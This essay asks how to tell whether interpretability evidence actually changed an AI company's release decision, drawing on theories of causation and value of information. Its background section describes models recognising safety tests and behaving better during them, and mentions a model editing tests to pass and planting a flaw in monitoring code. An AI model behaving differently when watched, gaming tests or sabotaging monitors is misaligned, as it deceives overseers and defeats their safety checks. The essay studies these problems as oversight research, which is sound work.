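# Would the Decision Have Been Different? Counterfactual Tests of Interpretability's Influence on AI Deployment

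## Background: evidence from model internals and how release decisions are made

Before an AI company releases a new language model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Most of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. In recent years, some companies have also reported findings from interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behavior by examining the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

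Suppose a company's model did well on every safety test, but a researcher then finds that a pattern of internal activity associated with the idea "this is a test" was strong during most of those tests. The executives read her finding along with dozens of other results. A week later the company releases the model, delays it by a month, or offers it only to a few selected customers. The decision alone doesn't show whether the finding mattered. If the company delayed, it may have had enough other reasons to do so. If it released the model, the executives may have ignored the finding, judged the risk tolerable, or asked for a repair first. The public announcement could read the same in each case.

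### Reading and changing a model's internals

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through many layers, each of which rewrites it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Anyone who has the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) can record the activations or overwrite them while the model runs. It is much harder to work out what the activations represent. A few single neurons track one recognizable concept, but most respond to a mix of unrelated ones. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that this mixing lets a model express more concepts than it has neurons.

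A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this mixture. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction *d* is a feature, and its coefficient *f* measures how strongly that feature is present in a piece of text. For any given text, nearly all the coefficients are zero. Researchers collect the texts in which a feature is strong and look for what they have in common. One feature Amodei mentions is strong in texts that involve literal or figurative hedging or hesitating. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. So if researchers search the features they have found for one that represents deceit and find none, that is weak evidence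 that the model has no such concept.

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as harmful intent. She might record a model's activations on a thousand requests for help with burglary and a thousand harmless questions about locks, then train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier scores new requests for harmful intent. Probes are fast and take little compute, but they learn whatever separates the two sets, which may be tone or length rather than intent.

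In steering, a researcher picks a direction *v* that represents a concept, replaces the activations *x* with *x* + *αv*, and observes how the model behaves. A positive *α* strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering tests whether a model's behavior depends on a piece of information, whereas a probe can show only that the information is present.

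Activation verbalizers are language models that take another model's activations as input and describe in ordinary words what they represent. For example, a coding model might write that it is fixing a bug while the verbalizer, given the coding model's activations at that moment, writes "considering whether to edit the test so that it passes". Verbalizers are appealing because anyone can read their output, but that output can be fluent but wrong, so it needs to be checked by another method.

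Everything that researchers learn in these ways counts as internals-based evidence. A behavioral evaluation uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. For example, a tester might give the model a programming task with an easy way to cheat, repeat it a thousand times and count how often it cheats. The advantage of this approach is that it measures the model's conduct, which is what people worry about. Someone who reports a suspicious feature still has to argue from the feature to what the model will do.

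### Evaluation awareness

The main reason to want internals-based evidence anyway is that models can recognize tests. This recognition, whether or not the model states it, is called evaluation awareness. When an evaluation-aware model behaves well in a test, it may behave well generally or only when it recognizes a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *m* when it does not suspect a test, recognizes a share *a* of tests, and never misbehaves in the tests it recognizes. The tester then observes a misbehavior rate of (1 − *a*)*m*. With invented values of *m* = 4% and *a* = 95%, the observed rate is 0.2%, but the rate among ordinary users, whom the model seldom takes for testers, would be closer to 4%. Running more trials of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely.

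A model sometimes reveals this awareness by writing in its reasoning that the situation looks staged, but it may not. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, Anthropic disclosed that late in testing it had found oversights that put it at risk of overestimating how reliable it is to monitor a model's reasoning. Amodei's essay raises the more general concern that outward behavior is poor evidence when testing for deceit, much as asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist reveals little.

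Internals-based methods offer two ways around the problem. A feature or probe for "this is a test" gives a rough estimate of *a*, even when the model writes nothing about being tested. Testers can also use steering to lower *a* and then rerun the evaluation. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recounts how Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0% misaligned on Anthropic's evaluations because it was far better than its predecessors at telling when it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test", minus those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the result while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, which made the evaluation usable again.

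If a steered model misbehaves more, it may no longer recognize the test, or the steering may have damaged something else, such as its general caution. Researchers can steer with random directions of the same size for comparison, which helps but does not fully separate the two explanations.

### Who decides on a release, and what the options are

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, sets out the company's formal procedure. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, the company's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then receive the report and the comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment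 and development. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in the company's governance, but need explicit approval from both only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. If a model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic publishes a discussion of what has changed, and the experts' findings go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination. The discussion often appears in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and its release decision.

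Under this policy, Anthropic plans to conduct alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" (the study of a model's internal mechanisms) at the stage when AI systems could automate AI research. This commits the company to including the evidence, but does not set a result at which it would hold a model back. A Risk Report must contain the evidence, the safeguards and the reasoning, but the list of required contents does not include which evidence changed the conclusion.

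OpenAI divides the roles differently. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's advice can range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. A model at the "High" capability level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

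OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists these sources of evidence for such decisions: model evaluations, outside research, literature reviews, market analyses, expert consultation, experience with deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents. It does not list evidence from model internals separately, though "a range of model evaluations" is broad enough to include it.

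The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. Evaluators test for signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and the company reviews it before external launch.

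The options are wider than release or no release, and 2026 supplied examples of most of them:

- **Restricted access.** Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, largely because of its hacking skills. Earlier, it had let staff use the model widely only after a 24-hour alignment review.
- **Added safeguards.** In August OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. By September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had designated the model Critical, which meant stronger safeguards.
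- **Delay.** Anthropic put off the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.
- **Retraining.** Anthropic's risk assessments also inform how, and whether, it continues to train a model, so a bad finding can lead to a changed model instead of a changed release date.

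Two of these cases show how much is decided outside the formal procedures. Anthropic stated explicitly that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from any requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the pre-training delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Executives can choose to be more cautious than their rules require without pointing to any particular result.

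### The dispute over interpretability's practical effects

In a 2025 essay, Amodei argued that interpretability should play a large part in these decisions. He reasoned that because nobody programs a model's choices line by line, developers cannot predict its misbehavior well or rule it out, and that if outward behavior is unreliable evidence of deceit, they have to look inside the model. He hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and he thought such tests would likely be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also conceded that there was still a gap between identifying a model's concepts and using that knowledge to reduce risk.

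Nanda once shared much of this hope but has since given up its strongest form. He doubts interpretability's reliability because its tools describe a model's activations only approximately, and because showing that a model contains no deception is far harder than finding an instance of it. He thinks interpretability should be used alongside behavioral methods, which are also imperfect, and is worth including if it catches some of what they miss.

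Work by Nanda's own team pushed him the same way. They spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and at first tried to improve a score for how well the tool reconstructs a model, which he says taught him little. Then they asked what the tool was good for. It did well when researchers had no idea what was going on in a model and needed hypotheses, but it did worse than linear probes and simple steering when they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on current models that stands in for it, and aims to explore for about two weeks before looking for an objective check. Nanda is scathing about the older ambition of near-complete reverse engineering, which he thinks contributed nothing to the Sonnet 4.5 result. That result came from a subtraction.

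He does see a use for deeper investigation when a model has already done something alarming, such as planting a security flaw in monitoring code. The model may simply have been confused, and he expects no proper response unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. Interpretability would then influence the decision by helping to persuade the people in charge to act.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability work by whether its insights guide actions outside the field, and defines those actions as human decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". It grades work on how concretely the work specifies an action and how well tests support that action's usefulness. Such a standard seems needed, since 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this theme were flagged by at least one reviewer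 as insufficiently actionable.

Neither scale measures the "otherwise" in the definition, because a recommendation can be exact, well tested and useful and still match what the company was going to do anyway. The checklist from Orgad and colleagues comes closer where it calls for a method to beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, since a finding that a simpler method would also have produced is unlikely to have changed anything. Orgad and colleagues also partly grant the objection that exploratory work can prove useful late and indirectly. Early studies of how models store facts recommended no particular action, yet later researchers built methods for editing models on them. Those studies would have scored lower under a strict demand for visible effects.

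In release decisions, there is a wide gap between using interpretability and being influenced by it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on how well they can look inside it and on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. Steering on Sonnet 4.5 relates to the first condition, and it clearly changed what Anthropic could learn from its evaluations. Determining whether it also changed the release decision requires a counterfactual test. A release decision depended on an internals-based finding if the developer, knowing everything else it knew, would have decided differently had the finding been absent or come out the other way.

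## Stating the counterfactual precisely

That definition is still too vague to apply to a real decision. Imagining that a finding never existed is different from imagining that it came out the other way, and "decided differently" could mean anything from cancelling a release to rewording one sentence of a system card. Philosophers have worked on the same vagueness in everyday causal claims for half a century, and their tools apply here with few changes.

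### Dependence between a finding and a decision

David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) starts from the ordinary idea that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. To make "would have happened" exact, Lewis compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The sentence "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds if some world with both A and C is more like the actual world than any world with A but without C.

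On this account, whether one event occurs depends on whether another occurs if two conditionals are true. Suppose an interpretability team finds nothing alarming and the company releases the model. The decision depended on the finding if:

1. given a clean finding, the company would have released the model, and
2. given an alarming finding, it would have held the model back.

The clean finding and the release both happened, so conditional 1 is automatically true in Lewis's logic. Whether the release depended on the finding is therefore decided by conditional 2. That conditional is about a meeting that never took place, so even a complete record of what the company found and did would not settle whether it is true.

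Lewis also allowed for dependence between longer lists of alternatives, and measurement was one of his main examples. A working barometer would have given a different reading for each different air pressure. A stuck barometer may happen to show the right number today, but its reading doesn't depend on the pressure. Similarly, after a clean finding, a company that releases its models whatever the researchers find will look just like a company that took the finding into account.

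In conditional 2, only the internal finding changes. The model keeps whatever flaws it had, and the behavioral results stay the same. This follows Lewis's standard reading of counterfactuals, in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, the past stays as it was until about the moment of the imagined change. Lewis ruled out "backtracking" from an imagined effect to its cause. It would be backtracking to reason that if the finding had been alarming, the model must have been worse, so it would have failed the behavioral tests too and the company would have held it back. That conclusion may be true, but the reasoning attributes to the finding an effect of the behavioral tests.

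Many philosophers now express dependence with structural equations instead of possible worlds. For a release decision, the equation is

*D* = *f*(*I*, *B*, *C*)

where *D* is the decision, *I* is the internals-based evidence, *B* is the behavioral evidence and *C* is everything else that mattered, such as the available safeguards and commercial pressure. The function *f* is the rule, mostly unwritten, by which the people in charge turn all this into a decision. The equation stands for a large set of conditionals, one for every combination of values on the right-hand side. To find out whether *D* depends on *I*, replace the actual value of *I* with another, leave the other equations alone, and work out *D* again. If some alternative value of *I* yields a different *D*, the decision depended on the internals-based evidence.

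Suppose the company follows a simple rule and holds a model back if either the internal finding or the behavioral results are alarming. The decision then depends on the internal finding only when the behavioral results are clean, because alarming behavioral results are enough to hold the model back. A policy that lists interpretability among its inputs therefore shows only that *I* appears somewhere in the equation. To tell whether a particular decision depended on *I*, we also need to know the values of *B* and *C* at the time.

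In "holding the rest fixed", an analyst should fix only what the finding would not have affected, because an alarming finding often leads to more work. Suppose it would have prompted another week of behavioral tests, and those tests would have persuaded the executives to delay. An analyst who holds all the behavioral evidence at its actual value will miss this influence. She can ask separately whether the finding would have persuaded the executives to delay without the extra tests.

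Committee decisions are also not fully predictable. An alarming finding might have raised the chance of a delay from 10% to 60%. It's then false that the company *would* have delayed, but the finding clearly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Lewis later extended his account to such cases: one event depends on another if its chance would have been much lower without the other. Lewis didn't specify how much lower, so anyone who claims that a finding influenced a decision should give both chances if they can be estimated.

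Dependence is also narrower than causation. In Lewis's theory, if a decision depends on a finding, the finding caused it. But a finding can also cause a decision that would have happened anyway for another reason, as cases of overdetermination suggest. A finding can therefore contribute to a decision without changing it, and the equation for *D* covers only whether the decision would have been different.

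### What to put in place of the actual finding

Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill, because she is allergic to coconut. Whether the theft made her ill depends on what she would have done instead. She would have been fine if she had left the shop with nothing, but just as ill if she had paid for the cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this story to introduce contrastive accounts of causation, on which a full causal claim has the form "*this* rather than *that* caused *this effect* rather than *that effect*". The claim that interpretability influenced a release leaves out both alternatives. The actual finding could be compared with at least three alternatives, and they give different answers.

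In one counterfactual, the test gives the opposite result, alarming instead of clean or clean instead of alarming. The company still has its interpretability team, the team still runs the test on the same model, and the executives still read the result. Comparing this case with what happened is the most direct check on whether the executives took the result into account.

Another version of the counterfactual is that nobody ran the test. Lewis observed in *Causation As Influence* (2000) that when people suppose that a cause was absent, they imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history". For a test, that means no result, no discussion of the result and no rumor that the team was worried. What happens next depends on how the company treats a missing result. If the test was optional, the executives may not have noticed that nobody had run it. If company policy required it, its absence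 could block a release as firmly as a bad result.

The most distant alternative is that the research program never existed and its staff did other safety work. This changes much more than *I*. They might have written better behavioral tests, which would change *B*, or built better monitoring, which would change *C*. Without the program, the company might also have understood its models less well in ways that no single test reveals.

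The invented cases below show how the answer can change with the alternative used for comparison. Each of the last three columns gives what the company would have done under one alternative. The decision depended on interpretability, relative to that alternative, if the entry differs from what the company actually did.

| What actually happened | Test came out the other way | Test never run | Program never existed |
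|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result, model released; the test was optional | Held back | Released | Released |
| Clean result, model released; company policy required the test | Held back | Held back | Released, because there would be no such policy |
| Alarming result, model held back; no other test had caught the flaw | Released | Released | Held back, because the staff would have built a behavioral test that caught the flaw |
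| Alarming behavioral results, model held back; the internal test was too noisy to sway anyone, but earlier interpretability research had led to more realistic behavioral tests | Held back | Held back | Released, because the model would have recognized the older tests and passed them |

In the case of the flaw that no other test had caught, a reporter could truthfully write that interpretability stopped a dangerous release, and a critic could truthfully reply that the company would have been just as safe without an interpretability team. Both could be right because they would be comparing what happened with different alternatives. In the case of the noisy test, the decision would have been the same without the test but different without the program.

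The right alternative depends on who is asking. An executive choosing whether to run the test on the next model needs to compare running it with not running it. A funder choosing between interpretability and other safety research needs to compare the actual world with one in which the program never existed, which is by far the hardest comparison to assess. Lewis remarked that over long intervals historical counterfactuals become "so very speculative that nothing much can be known" about what depended on what. A decade of different research is such an interval, because nobody knows what a few dozen talented people would have discovered if they had worked on something else.

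Even "the test came out the other way" can describe many different results. Suppose a probe for deception flagged 2% of a model's answers. If it had flagged 2.1% instead, the decision would surely have been the same, so almost no finding matters if we consider only the smallest change. But nearly any company would cancel a release if its researchers found unmistakable plans for sabotage in the model's activations, so almost every finding matters if we allow any imaginable result.

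*Causation As Influence* avoids this problem by considering a range of variants. One event influences another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" variants of the first would have led to variants of the second, at least some of which differ. For the probe, an analyst might find that the company would have done nothing at 3%, run more tests at 15% and delayed the release at 40%. That pattern is more informative than a yes or no. It also allows for degrees of influence, since a decision that would have changed at 5% was more sensitive to the probe than one that would have changed only at 90%.

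"Not-too-distant" is the weak point because the theory needs some measure of distance between variants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. For safety tests, a fairly natural limit is to count only results that the team, before running the test, thought it had a real chance of getting on that model. If the team never thought the probe could flag more than 10% of answers, a delay that would have happened only at 40% is not evidence of influence.

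### How finely to describe the decision

The same problem arises for the outcome. In a footnote to his 1973 paper, Lewis imagined that Socrates had fled Athens and been eaten by a lion. We could still call this "the death of Socrates", but it would be a different event from his actual death. Likewise, if a company had released a model to selected partners in June instead of to everyone in May, we could still call this "the release of the model". Whether the company made a different decision or the same decision with different details is partly a matter of how people talk. Lewis later concluded that ordinary speech does not settle how much an event can change before it becomes another event.

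Describing outcomes too coarsely hides real effects. Lewis gives the example of Ned Kelly, an Australian outlaw who was hanged. Kelly would have died eventually anyway, but nobody concludes that the hanging did not cause his death. Similarly, if a company intends to release every model eventually, and the only outcomes considered are "released" and "never released", a finding that led to six months of repairs would count as having made no difference.

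Very fine descriptions have the opposite fault, because they make nearly everything that came before an event one of its causes. If poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the exact time and manner of the victim's death depend on his dinner as well as on the poison. Lewis added that the gravity of a distant planet makes a minute difference to how a bottle shatters when a rock hits it. Similarly, any internals-based finding that a company reports in a system card changes the card's text. If the wording counts as part of the decision, then every reported finding influenced the decision, including those the executives never read.

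Lewis replied that people are entitled to ignore negligible differences, just as they call a box empty when it contains a little dust. This works for differences on distant planets, but it helps less with a release, because people disagree about which differences are negligible. A two-week delay may matter little to users but a lot to a company racing a competitor.

A better approach is to say which part of the outcome changed. Jonathan Bennett, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia, imagined that December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would deny that the rain caused the fire, but would agree that it caused the delay. The same treatment works for release decisions if *D* is a list instead of a single answer:

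*D* = (release or not, date, who gets access, safeguards, stated level of risk)

Suppose a company plans a general release on May 1 with its usual monitoring. Its researchers then find that the model recognized most of its safety tests. The company reruns some of them, releases the model to everyone on May 15 with the same monitoring, and adds a page to the system card. If the company would otherwise have kept to its plan, the finding delayed the release by two weeks but did not change whether the model was released, who could use it, or what safeguards it had. It would be misleading to say either that interpretability changed the release decision or that it changed nothing.

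The last item on the list covers only the company's conclusion about risk, not the rest of the wording. If a finding moves that conclusion from "very low" to "moderate", customers and regulators may act differently even if the release goes ahead unchanged. If the finding adds only a description of the test, the text does depend on it, but trivially. Access and safeguards can reasonably be given more weight than anything in the text, because they determine what the model can do to people and which people it can affect.

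### Findings that reassure

A developer's tests often turn up nothing serious enough to stop a release, and the release goes ahead. The decision can still have depended on the internals-based evidence, even though the company did what it was already planning to do. Suppose someone who wants to buy a house pays for a survey, the surveyor finds no serious problems, and she buys it. She would have bought the house without a survey, so the survey didn't change her decision. But her decision did depend on what the survey found, because she would have walked away if the surveyor had found that the foundations were sinking.

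"The decision was changed" and "an adverse result would have changed it" are therefore separate claims. The first compares the actual decision with what the company would have done without the test. The second compares it with what the company would have done after a bad result, and it can be true of a company that has never delayed anything. The second claim is also much harder to verify, because nobody has seen the executives respond to such a result. They may sincerely believe that they would have stopped the release and be wrong, since stopping looks easier when the choice is hypothetical. This is one reason people are interested in commitments made before results are known.

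Reassurance can also change a decision. Suppose the house buyer had heard about sinking foundations on the same street and had decided not to buy unless a survey came back clean. The clean survey is then why she bought the house. The same is true of a release whenever the company's default is to hold the model back. Anthropic, for example, required a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before staff could use the model widely, though this requirement applied to the review as a whole and not to any part of it that examined the model's internals. How much a clean finding matters therefore depends on what the company would have done without one.

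### What a test is worth before anyone sees the result

If a test usually reassures, and a reassuring result usually leaves the decision where it was, why run the test? Decision theorists answer by calculating its value of information, which is how much better the company can expect to do by deciding after it sees the result instead of before:

value of the test = (average value of the best choice after each result) − (value of the best choice without the test)

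The average weights each result by its probability. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health* calls this the expected value of sample information, the benefit expected from collecting one particular set of data. It cannot exceed the expected value of perfect information, which is the benefit of removing all uncertainty.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw. Releasing it is worth +1 if it is safe and −30 if it is flawed, and holding it back is worth 0. An internals-based test catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of safe models.

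Without the test, releasing the model is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38 on average. That is better than 0, so the company releases it. With the test, the company releases the model after a clean result and holds it back after an alarm:

| Situation | Probability | Value without the test | Value with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model, clean result | 88.2% | +1 | +1 |
| Safe model, false alarm | 9.8% | +1 | 0 |
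| Flawed model, test catches it | 1.4% | −30 | 0 |
| Flawed model, test misses it | 0.6% | −30 | −30 |
| **Average** | | **0.38** | **0.702** |

The test is worth 0.702 − 0.38 = 0.322, or about a third of the value of releasing a safe model. A perfect test would be worth 0.60. The test is valuable even though it usually doesn't change the company's decision. In 88.8% of cases the result is clean, and the company releases the model as it would have without the test.

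When the test changes the decision, it usually holds back a safe model. It raises an alarm in 11.2% of cases, and seven out of eight alarms are false. Each false alarm costs the company 1, while each flaw caught saves 30, so the total savings exceed the losses. Someone who judged the test only by the delays it caused might wrongly conclude that the company should drop it, because most of those delays were unnecessary.

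An alarm changes the decision because it raises the probability of a flaw from 2% to 12.5%. With these payoffs, releasing the model is worthwhile only if that probability is below 1/31, or about 3.2%. A clean result lowers it to about 0.7%, which doesn't change the decision because the original 2% was already below the threshold.

The more false alarms the test gives, the less each alarm raises the probability of a flaw. Once the false-alarm rate passes about 43%, an alarm no longer lifts that probability above 3.2%, so the company should release the model whatever the result. At a rate of 50%, for example, an alarm raises the probability only to 2.8%. The test is still informative, because it flags flawed models more often than safe ones, but it is worth nothing to the company because no result would change the decision.

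In *Don't Look Now*, Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow argue that Good's theorem, which says it is always rational to gather free and reliable information before deciding, may be false. They think better advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". In their view, looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Even if Good's theorem is true, a free and accurate test cannot improve the release decision when the company will do the same thing after every result, although the test may still be useful for later research.

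Doctors face a similar choice when they can withhold a treatment, test the patient first, or treat without testing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that separate these options. The invented release test also has two thresholds, if running it costs nothing. It can change the decision only when the probability of a flaw before the test is between about 0.5% and about 9.1%. Below that range, the release should go ahead even after an alarm, and above it, the release should be stopped even after a clean result.

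Within those limits, the default determines which test result changes the decision. Suppose the probability of a flaw is 5% instead of 2%. Without the test, the company should now hold the model back, because releasing it is worth −0.55 on average. A clean result lowers the probability to about 1.7%, and the company releases the model. Clean results come up 87% of the time, so the test changes the decision that often, always from holding the model back to releasing it. The test's accuracy is the same as before, and its value is slightly higher, at about 0.41.

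These calculations assume that the executives act on the result. If there is a chance *q* that they would release the model despite an alarm, the value of the original test falls to 0.322 × (1 − *q*), which is zero if they would always release it. The value of information is therefore what a test could contribute if conditional 2 were true, and someone still has to establish whether it is.

A release after an alarm also doesn't prove that the executives ignored the alarm. If they think releasing a flawed model would be worth −5 instead of −30, a 12.5% chance of a flaw is low enough to go ahead. Critics may think −5 is far too mild, but then they are disputing the company's estimate of harm, not its use of interpretability.

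A real test also takes time and staff. In the original example, the company should run it only if the losses from the delay and the work total less than 0.322. Chemical regulators face a similar problem, and *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* applies this kind of analysis to toxicity tests, including their duration and cost.

The largest difficulty in practice is that no developer knows that the chance of a dangerous flaw is 2%. It might know only that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%. The invented test is worthless at either end of that range, because whatever the test shows, the company should release the model at 0.1% and hold it back at 10%. In the middle, the test is worth a lot. The company cannot average over the range, because it cannot say how likely each figure is. *Can free evidence be bad?* identifies a more fundamental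 problem. It concludes that, under the plausible existing theories of how to decide with imprecise beliefs, Good's theorem no longer holds in general, so even free evidence is not always worth having. A single figure for a test's value is therefore best read as an illustration of how the decision responds to evidence, and a range of figures is more honest.

The calculation must also use the probability of a flaw that remains after the behavioral tests. If those tests have already lowered it from 2% to 0.4%, the company should release the model even if the internal test raises an alarm, so the value of the internal test falls from 0.322 to zero.

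## When behavioral tests would have led to the same decision

A flaw that shows up in a model's activations often shows up in its behavior as well. When researchers find it in both places and the behavioral evidence would have led to the same decision, the counterfactual test oddly shows that interpretability had no influence, even though it also revealed the flaw.

Take again the company that holds a model back after either kind of alarm. With 1 for an alarm and for a decision to hold the model back, and 0 otherwise, its rule is

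*D* = *B* or *I*

Suppose the behavioral testing team and the interpretability team each find a problem serious enough to hold the model back. By the strict test, neither team influenced the decision, because the other team's finding would have been enough on its own. Yet the company plainly acted on what its testers found, and it would have released the model if both teams had found nothing.

This is called overdetermination. Each of two reasons was enough for the decision, so removing either one would not have changed it. The counterfactual test fails here because it changes only one reason at a time. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes the general point that, in such cases, intervening on any one of the candidate causes leaves the outcome unchanged.

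Whether a decision is overdetermined depends on the company's rule and the results. Under the rule above, an alarm from either team stops a release, so a release depends on both results being clean. Only delays can be overdetermined, which happens when both teams raise an alarm. If a company instead delays a model only when both teams raise an alarm, its delays depend on both alarms. Its releases are overdetermined when both results are clean, because one alarm would not have stopped them.

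### Which finding came first

Executives rarely receive all their evidence at once. Suppose behavioral results lead them to cancel a release on Monday, and the interpretability team reports an alarming finding about the model on Thursday. The finding would have been enough to stop the release, but it came too late to influence the decision.

Philosophers call this preemption. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example from the philosophers Paul and Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, and the strict test again doesn't count her throw as a cause. But in this case most people have no doubt that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

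To represent the difference, we need a variable for what happened between the findings and the decision. Let *H* be 1 if the executives cancel the release because of the internal finding. They can do this only if they haven't already canceled it on Monday, so

*H* = *I* and not *B*

*D* = *B* or *H*

Both alarms sounded, but *H* is 0. Without *H*, this case would have the same model as the case in which both alarms arrived together.

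The same requirement applies to evidence. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a survey of this approach to causation, explains that showing which of two potential causes acted requires a variable whose value depends on the answer. In a murder trial with two gunmen, it might be the side the bullet entered from. For a canceled release, it might be a dated memo or the minutes of Monday's meeting. If only a file containing two alarming reports survives, nobody can tell whether the executives considered them together or acted on one before seeing the other.

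The interpretability team may instead raise the alarm first, after which the executives stop the release and the behavioral testers turn to other work. Without the alarm, the testers would have kept testing and found the flaw themselves. This is substitution, and it differs from the Monday case because the testers never made their finding. A critic who says they would have found the flaw anyway is therefore making a claim about further tests that nobody ran.

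If the critic is right, the finding only revealed the flaw sooner. How much that matters depends on the release date. Suppose the finding came 20 days before the planned release, and without it the behavioral testers would have had a 5% chance of finding the flaw on each remaining day. The chance that they would have missed it and the company would have released a flawed model is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 80 days left, that chance is under 2%, so the finding almost certainly changed only the date on which the company stopped the release.

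### How theories of causation treat a redundant alarm

Several theories of causation are designed to count Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's, and they apply to the two alarms with little adjustment. They differ on how to treat alarms that arrive together.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, set out a definition that dates from 2005. Their idea is that an outcome may depend on a cause only under some contingency, meaning an imagined change to other variables. Roughly, one event is an actual cause of another if:

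1. both events happened;
2. under some contingency, changing the first event changes the outcome, and the contingency doesn't interfere with the process by which the first event led to the outcome;
3. the proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

If the behavioral results had been clean, the company would have held the model back after an internal alarm and released it without one, so the internal alarm is a cause. The behavioral alarm is a cause for the same reason. Halpern and Pearl illustrate this with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match alone would have burned it down. They acknowledge that under a purely counterfactual definition, neither match would be a cause, and only the fact that at least one arsonist lit a match would count.

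The ban on interference handles preemption. To test Thursday's finding, we again suppose that Monday's results were clean. The executives would then have canceled the release because of the internal finding, which they did not actually do. The definition requires that the cancellation still occur when such intermediate variables are set back to their actual values. With *B* imagined as 0 and *H* set back to 0, the company releases the model, so Thursday's finding is not a cause.

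Halpern later simplified the definition by allowing an analyst to hold other variables at their actual values but not to change them. The analyst can no longer suppose that the behavioral results were clean, because they were alarming, so neither alarm is a cause by itself. The two alarms together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". For Monday's decision, the analyst can hold *H* at its actual value of 0. The model would then have been deployed if the behavioral alarm had not occurred, so that alarm is a full cause.

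The modified definition has the advantage of distinguishing a company that needed only one alarm from a company that needed both. Under this definition, each alarm is a cause in its own right only if the company needed both, whereas under the 2005 definition each alarm is a cause in either case.

The modified definition is sensitive to which variables the analyst includes, though. Suppose the two alarms arrived together, but she still adds *H* to the model, reading it as "the internal alarm alone led to the decision". The behavioral alarm then becomes a full cause, and the internal alarm is no longer even part of a cause. If she instead adds a variable for "the behavioral alarm alone led to the decision", the roles reverse. Halpern considers this sensitivity a feature, since the choice of variables reflects what the analyst cares about. But it is a hazard when two teams are arguing over credit,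 so an analyst who adds *H* should be able to point to something in the company's records that corresponds to it.

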